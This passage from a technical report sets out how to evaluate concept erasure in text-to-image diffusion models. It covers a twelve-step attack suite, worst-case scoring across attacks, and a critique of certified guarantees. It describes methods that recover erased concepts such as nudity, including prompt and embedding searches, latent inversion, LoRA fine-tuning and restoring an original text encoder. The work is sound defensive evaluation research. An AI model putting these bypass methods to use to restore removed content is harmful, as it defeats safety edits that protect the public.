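| UnlearnDiffAtk on Ablating Concepts | The model resists prompt search (the natural reading) | 17.0% attack success | Ordinary prompts succeeded 32.2% of the time | Count ordinary prompts as an attack |

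The classifier result is the clearest of these cases, because mistakes are easy to check. ESD's failure is also fairly clear, although a learned token can carry some information about the concept. STEREO's failure is harder to interpret, because nobody gave the same head start to a model that never learned the concepts.

TINA made erasure look worse than it was, while the failed prompt search made it look better. Failed searches may be common. When Li and colleagues tested their attack, IVO, on nine erased models, they also ran P4D, which succeeded less often than ordinary prompts on seven of them. For Unified Concept Editing, ordinary prompts produced the erased concept in 31.3% of pictures and P4D in 17.1%. P4D ran on only a subset of the prompts, but a gap that large means it wasn't working as an attack.

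### Building the suite

*EMMA* lists four things that erasure papers commonly measure, none of which requires an attacker: how well the method suppresses its target, how well the model still generates other concepts, image quality, and running time.

Two published suites go further. Lu and colleagues combine prompt search, learned embeddings, masked images, partly denoised images and added noise, and recommend that practitioners use a varied set of tests. Weng and colleagues cover prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents, and test the last two with and without access to the erased model's weights. Research on image classifiers is the source for writing down a threat model, designing an attack for the specific defence and scoring each item by the strongest attack against it. Xue and colleagues proposed using agents, and several groups have tested fine-tuning. This report combines these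 requirements into one list and adds the same controls for every attack, but the list is not an established standard.

1. Write down the threat model before running any test. It should cover what the attacker knows, can access, can change and can spend, and also where the concept ends. Lu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether erasing Van Gogh's style should remove Edvard Munch's as well. The judge needs an answer before it can score anything.

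2. Test the exact model that people will use. Li and colleagues' own erasure method, CeFlune, suppressed five concepts 96.2% of the time on average when it erased each from a separate copy. When it erased all five from one model, the average fell to 83.9%, and for churches it fell from 88% to 67%. Results for the separate copies would have overstated how well the combined model worked.

3. Run ordinary prompts and paraphrases, both direct and indirect. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 pictures from each erased model this way. Unified Concept Editing still drew churches in 85.9% of them, and RECE in 7.0%. With nudity as the target, Safe Latent Diffusion failed on 85.5% of explicit prompts, nearly as often as the original model (88.2%), but on only 14.1% of I2P's sexual prompts. Zhu describes weight edits as stable across the two lists, yet ESD's rate was 9.8% on one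 and 1.9% on the other. For a broad concept such as "vehicle", the list also needs cars and buses.

4. Run prompt and embedding searches on this model. Replayed prompts are only a cheap first check. Use more than one kind of search. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) describes BEAP, which looks for natural-language prompts without using the weights. Across five erasure methods it brought back explicit content 97.8% of the time, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which does use them and so must have missed many prompts that work.

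5. Include pictures and latents, and measure how much they contribute. Against ESD, IVO succeeded 95.42% of the time when it started from the latent of a reference picture and 60.83% when it started from random noise. The picture helps, but the attack works more than half the time without one. Even the random start needs a negative control, because the original model's predictions guide the search.

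6. Design at least one attack for this defence, with a term aimed at each part that could fail, as the developers of DSS did. Access to the weights is not enough. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call P4D adaptive because it uses the erased model's gradients, but its objective is the same for every erasure method.

7. If the weights will be public, fine-tune the model on unrelated pictures and then on the erased concept. Li and colleagues trained small LoRA add-ons on 2,000 pictures in Van Gogh's style. After 100 steps, a lenient classifier found the style in every picture from CeFlune, up from 1% before. It found the style in only 27.5% of AdvUnlearn's pictures, probably because the add-ons left its edited text encoder alone. Testers should also try putting the original encoder back, and run the same training on a model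 that never learned the style.

8. Have language-model agents or people look for failures that the other searches miss, as Xue and colleagues' agents did for styles and characters. A public service should face human testers in any case.

9. Raise the budget until success levels off. Mansi and colleagues attacked three erased versions of SD-Turbo, a fast generator, with between 100 and 10,000 queries. At 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for all three. At 10,000 it had reached 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for Unified Concept Editing, and it was still rising. If testers have to stop during a rise, the claim should name the budget. A flat curve may only mean that the search got stuck, so they should also try new starting points.

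10. Give every attack a positive and a negative control, and give ordinary prompts as many tries as the attack gets. To check whether one component of a method helps, testers can attack the model with and without it, as *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) does for a new way of choosing noise in training. On one seed, the change cut Ring-A-Bell's successes against ESD from 92 to 80 out of 200, which could be chance. Over 20 seeds, the rate fell from 45.68% to 35.55%.

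11. Validate the judge on pictures that people have labelled, including pictures from attacks. Zhu gave the same pictures to several judges. Where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18% of a model's output, a judge built on CLIP flagged between 29% and 99%. They ranked the erasure methods identically, so either could support the statement that one method beats another. Neither could support a statement that a model fails less than 1% of the time.

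12. Publish the code, weights, prompts, seeds and judge settings. Lu and colleagues released their code, models and data, and Tae and colleagues list their budgets and seeds as well. The developers of AEGIS, Li and colleagues, report that it beats earlier methods by large margins against prompt attacks. In the IVO tests, by a different team also called Li and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 72.50% of the time against AEGIS and 58.11% against ESD. The teams used different prompts and judges, and possibly different copies of AEGIS. Shared files would let someone find out which difference mattered.

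The definition of a successful attack also depends on the claim being tested. *Erased but Exploitable* has a stricter score that requires a picture to match its prompt and look good, and Ring-A-Bell's success rate falls to zero under it for every erasure method. This score is a sensible test of whether an attacker gets a usable picture. But if the claim is that a concept such as "church" has been removed, a picture of a recognizable church still counts as a successful attack, even if the picture is ugly.

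### Scoring the suite as a whole

Different attacks find different failures, so a separate success rate for each attack understates what someone could do with all of them. To combine the results, testers need to apply every attack to the same fixed list of items, such as 100 scenes that should each contain a church. A learned token, for instance, can replace the word "church" in each scene's description.

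Write broken(i, a) = 1 if attack a produces a church for item i, and 0 otherwise. The score is

worst case = average over items i of [max over attacks a of broken(i, a)]

The ordinary prompt counts as one of the attacks.

Suppose three attacks break 20, 25 and 30 of 100 items. The worst case counts every item that at least one attack breaks. If the third attack breaks everything the other two break, the worst case is 30. If no two attacks break the same item, it is 20 + 25 + 30 = 75. If the first two break 10 of the same items and the third breaks none that they do, it is 20 + 25 − 10 + 30 = 65. The separate rates are the same in all three cases, so narrowing the range of 30 to 75 requires a record of which items each attack broke.

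Li and colleagues use "worst case" for something else in their IVO paper, the highest average that any single attack achieves:

max over attacks a of [average over items i of broken(i, a)]

In the example this gives 30 regardless of the overlap. Their headline comparison uses the mean over five attacks, which is even more forgiving because every weak attack lowers it. CeFlune's mean is 23.69%, but that includes 0% for Ring-A-Bell and 3.33% for P4D. RECALL, which searches for a picture to supply with the prompt, succeeded 45.00% of the time, and IVO 43.54%. All five attacks used the same 80 prompts for each concept, so computing the item-by-item score would require no new pictures. Based on the published averages, that score could be anywhere between 45% and 100%.

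A bigger suite also gives the judge more chances to be wrong, so the whole suite should be run on the negative control too, with the same scoring rule and number of tries.

### Matching the words to the tests

Erasure papers sometimes use security terms for tests that involve no attacker. *GrOCE* (2025) reports that an experiment confirms its method's "robustness". The experiment used 80 template prompts about four cartoon characters on three generators. It is useful evidence that the method works on more than one generator, but not that it resists attacks.

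The wording below uses invented numbers. Each row assumes the tests in the rows above it.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Wording an author could use |
|---|---|---|
| Listed prompts no longer work | Ordinary prompts and paraphrases, several seeds, a validated judge, the original model's rate | "From these prompts, the edited model drew a church in 12 of 1,500 pictures. The original did so in 1,240." |
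| Known attacks rarely work | Searches run on this model with rising budgets, scored by the worst case | "Five attacks, with up to 2,000 steps each, together produced a church for 14 of 100 scenes. Ordinary prompts did so for 3." |
| No attack found within a threat model | Every input the threat model allows, an attack designed for the defence, agents or people | "We tried to get churches from the hosted service using text alone. No attack, including one we built for this defence, beat ordinary prompts. We did not test uploaded pictures." |
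| Released weights resist restoration | Replacement of edited parts, fine-tuning on unrelated pictures and on the concept | "The edited model needed 380 training steps to draw churches reliably. A model trained without churches needed 400." |
| The concept is gone | Every kind of input, each with a control that never learned the concept | "In all our tests, the edited model drew churches no more readily than a model trained without them." |

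A claim of "no more readily" should come with the largest difference the test could have missed, because a small test will often fail to find a real difference. None of these tests supports a claim that a concept is "permanently" erased or that a model "cannot" generate it.

### Objections to the standard

The most practical objection is the time testing takes. Running UnlearnDiffAtk on 50 prompts takes more than a day on one GPU, while Unified Concept Editing erased parachutes in 1.4 seconds in Li and colleagues' comparison. A removal claim needs the same evidence however long the edit took, even if a day of testing seems excessive for an edit made in a second. Some erasure methods are also slow themselves, such as AdvUnlearn, which took 53 hours in the same comparison.

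Testers can save a lot of time and compute by running the fastest attacks first and stopping if the removal claim fails. Mansi and colleagues timed Ring-A-Bell at about four seconds and P4D at 114 minutes. Lu and colleagues trained their models and ran their whole suite on two GPUs, and shared frameworks such as *eval-unlearn* mean that each group doesn't have to rebuild the tests. Retraining a control model without the concept still takes a lot of compute, and pairs of small models are only a partial substitute. Authors who lack the resources to run the full suite can still make one of the weaker claims.

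Critics also point out, correctly, that no suite is ever complete because researchers will keep inventing attacks. A removal claim should therefore give its date and threat model. A new attack must first pass its own controls, as TINA's history shows. It then refutes the claim if it falls within the threat model, and otherwise shows that the claim was narrow. New attacks matter more when a company releases weights, because it can update a hosted service but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

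Erasure makes casual users less likely to generate the erased concept. In Weng and colleagues' tests, ordinary prompts produced the named object 96.1% of the time before erasure and at most 26.5% afterwards. Some may argue that erasure is meant for these users, who will never run a gradient search, and Kim and Qi note that several of the attacks need privileged access to the model. A developer who wants only this benefit can claim only that listed prompts rarely work, which takes far less testing.

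But casual users can use attacks that experts built. An expert can learn a token or train a small add-on and share the file, and others only have to load it. BEAP's prompts are in ordinary language, so anyone can copy them.

The most fundamental objection is that testing can't prove a concept is absent. Even 1,500 pictures without a church only limit how often similar prompts could produce one. The suite can't rule out that some input would produce a church, so testers instead measure whether the erased model is better at producing churches than a model that never learned about them. Other people can repeat that comparison and show if it was wrong.

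### What mathematical guarantees cover

A proof could avoid the limits of testing, and several papers offer guarantees of some kind. All of them cover much less than removal.

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe their method's guarantees as provable. They train a generator against a classifier that predicts from a picture whether the prompt mentioned the concept. If the pictures carry no information about this, they argue, no prompt can bring the concept back. But the proof assumes that training has fully succeeded, and it extends the result to attack prompts without showing that the model responds to them as it does to the training prompts. The condition can also be met without erasing the concept. If the concept were churches, a model that drew a church for every prompt would meet it.

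Their bound on the remaining information is also wrong as printed:

remaining information ≤ log[1 / (1 − 2e)]

e is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If the classifier never makes a mistake, the pictures reveal everything, yet the formula gives zero. If it can only guess (e = 0.5), nothing remains and the formula gives infinity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that new paraphrases may still bring back traces of a concept, and they measured a 2.3% success rate for a set of jailbreak prompts.

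*Semantic Surgery* (2025) subtracts the concept from the prompt's embedding before generation starts. Its theorem shows that the concept's score for the new embedding stays below a chosen threshold plus a small error, under three assumptions, including that the subtraction is nearly accurate and that the score changes smoothly with the embedding. The theorem covers only text embeddings, so it doesn't apply when a concept such as a church enters through a latent, or when a user runs the weights without the subtraction.

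Mansi and colleagues come closer to certifying what a model actually draws. They take prompts about a concept and move their embeddings along a direction that a simple classifier associates with it, within a limit. One classifier checks that each new embedding still expresses the concept, and a second looks for the concept in the resulting picture. They then compute

bound = embeddings that lost the concept + pictures that show it + both classifiers' error rates + sampling margins

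The certificate conservatively counts an embedding that lost the concept as a possible failure. For violence on an unedited SDXL-Turbo, the failure rate is at most 26.8% + 15.8% + 27.1% + 4.0% = 73.7%, with 99% confidence. Only 15.8 points of that come from pictures in which the classifier found violence.

Mansi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on two generators and three categories. Their main result is that the bound was higher than every attack success rate in 32 of 36 cases. They interpret the gap as risk that the attacks missed. Some of it may be, but poor classifiers can also make the bound high.

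In the other four cases, an attack succeeded more often than the bound. On art styles erased with MACE, P4D succeeded 50.2% of the time, above the certified 42.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only embeddings near the concept, because an attacker has no reason to stay there. The bound is also an average over those nearby embeddings, while an attacker would pick the ones that work best. The confidence level is doubtful too, since the calculation assumes independent samples but the 12,270 pictures came from 600 prompts.

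The certificate is a useful extra measurement, and at 25 minutes per run it takes less time than P4D. It can't replace the worst case over attacks, because it measures behavior on typical inputs near the concept's name.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies that limited changes to a prompt and image won't change a safety filter's decision. That guarantee could help a hosted service, but it doesn't limit what the generator can produce.

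Zhu offers a measurement that needs no attack prompt. The method adds a small push at each denoising step and searches for the gentlest set of pushes that makes the erased model draw the concept, as judged by two classifiers together. In theory, the smallest total effort equals

barrier = −log(probability that the model draws the concept unaided)

A probability of one in a thousand gives a barrier of about 6.9, but measured barriers don't match actual failure rates on this scale. RECE's barrier for nudity was 224.5, which would mean that the model essentially never produces it, yet nudity appeared in 1.4% of RECE's images from ordinary prompts. Zhu therefore claims only that the barrier ranks methods correctly. In all 18 comparisons between two methods applied to the same concept, the one with the higher barrier failed less often. Eleven of those comparisons involved Safe Latent Diffusion,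 which barely changes the barrier and is easy to rank last. The comparisons also used ordinary prompts, so a high barrier is not yet evidence of resistance to attack.

### What a release document should report

This evidence comes from research papers, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it doesn't show what companies test before they release an image generator. A release document that says a concept has been removed should give the threat model, the worst result across attacks alongside the no-attack baseline, the attack budget at which testing stopped, and the results for the control models. It should also identify the exact version tested and, for public weights, include results after fine-tuning. If those details are missing, a reader can safely assume only that some prompts no longer produce the concept.
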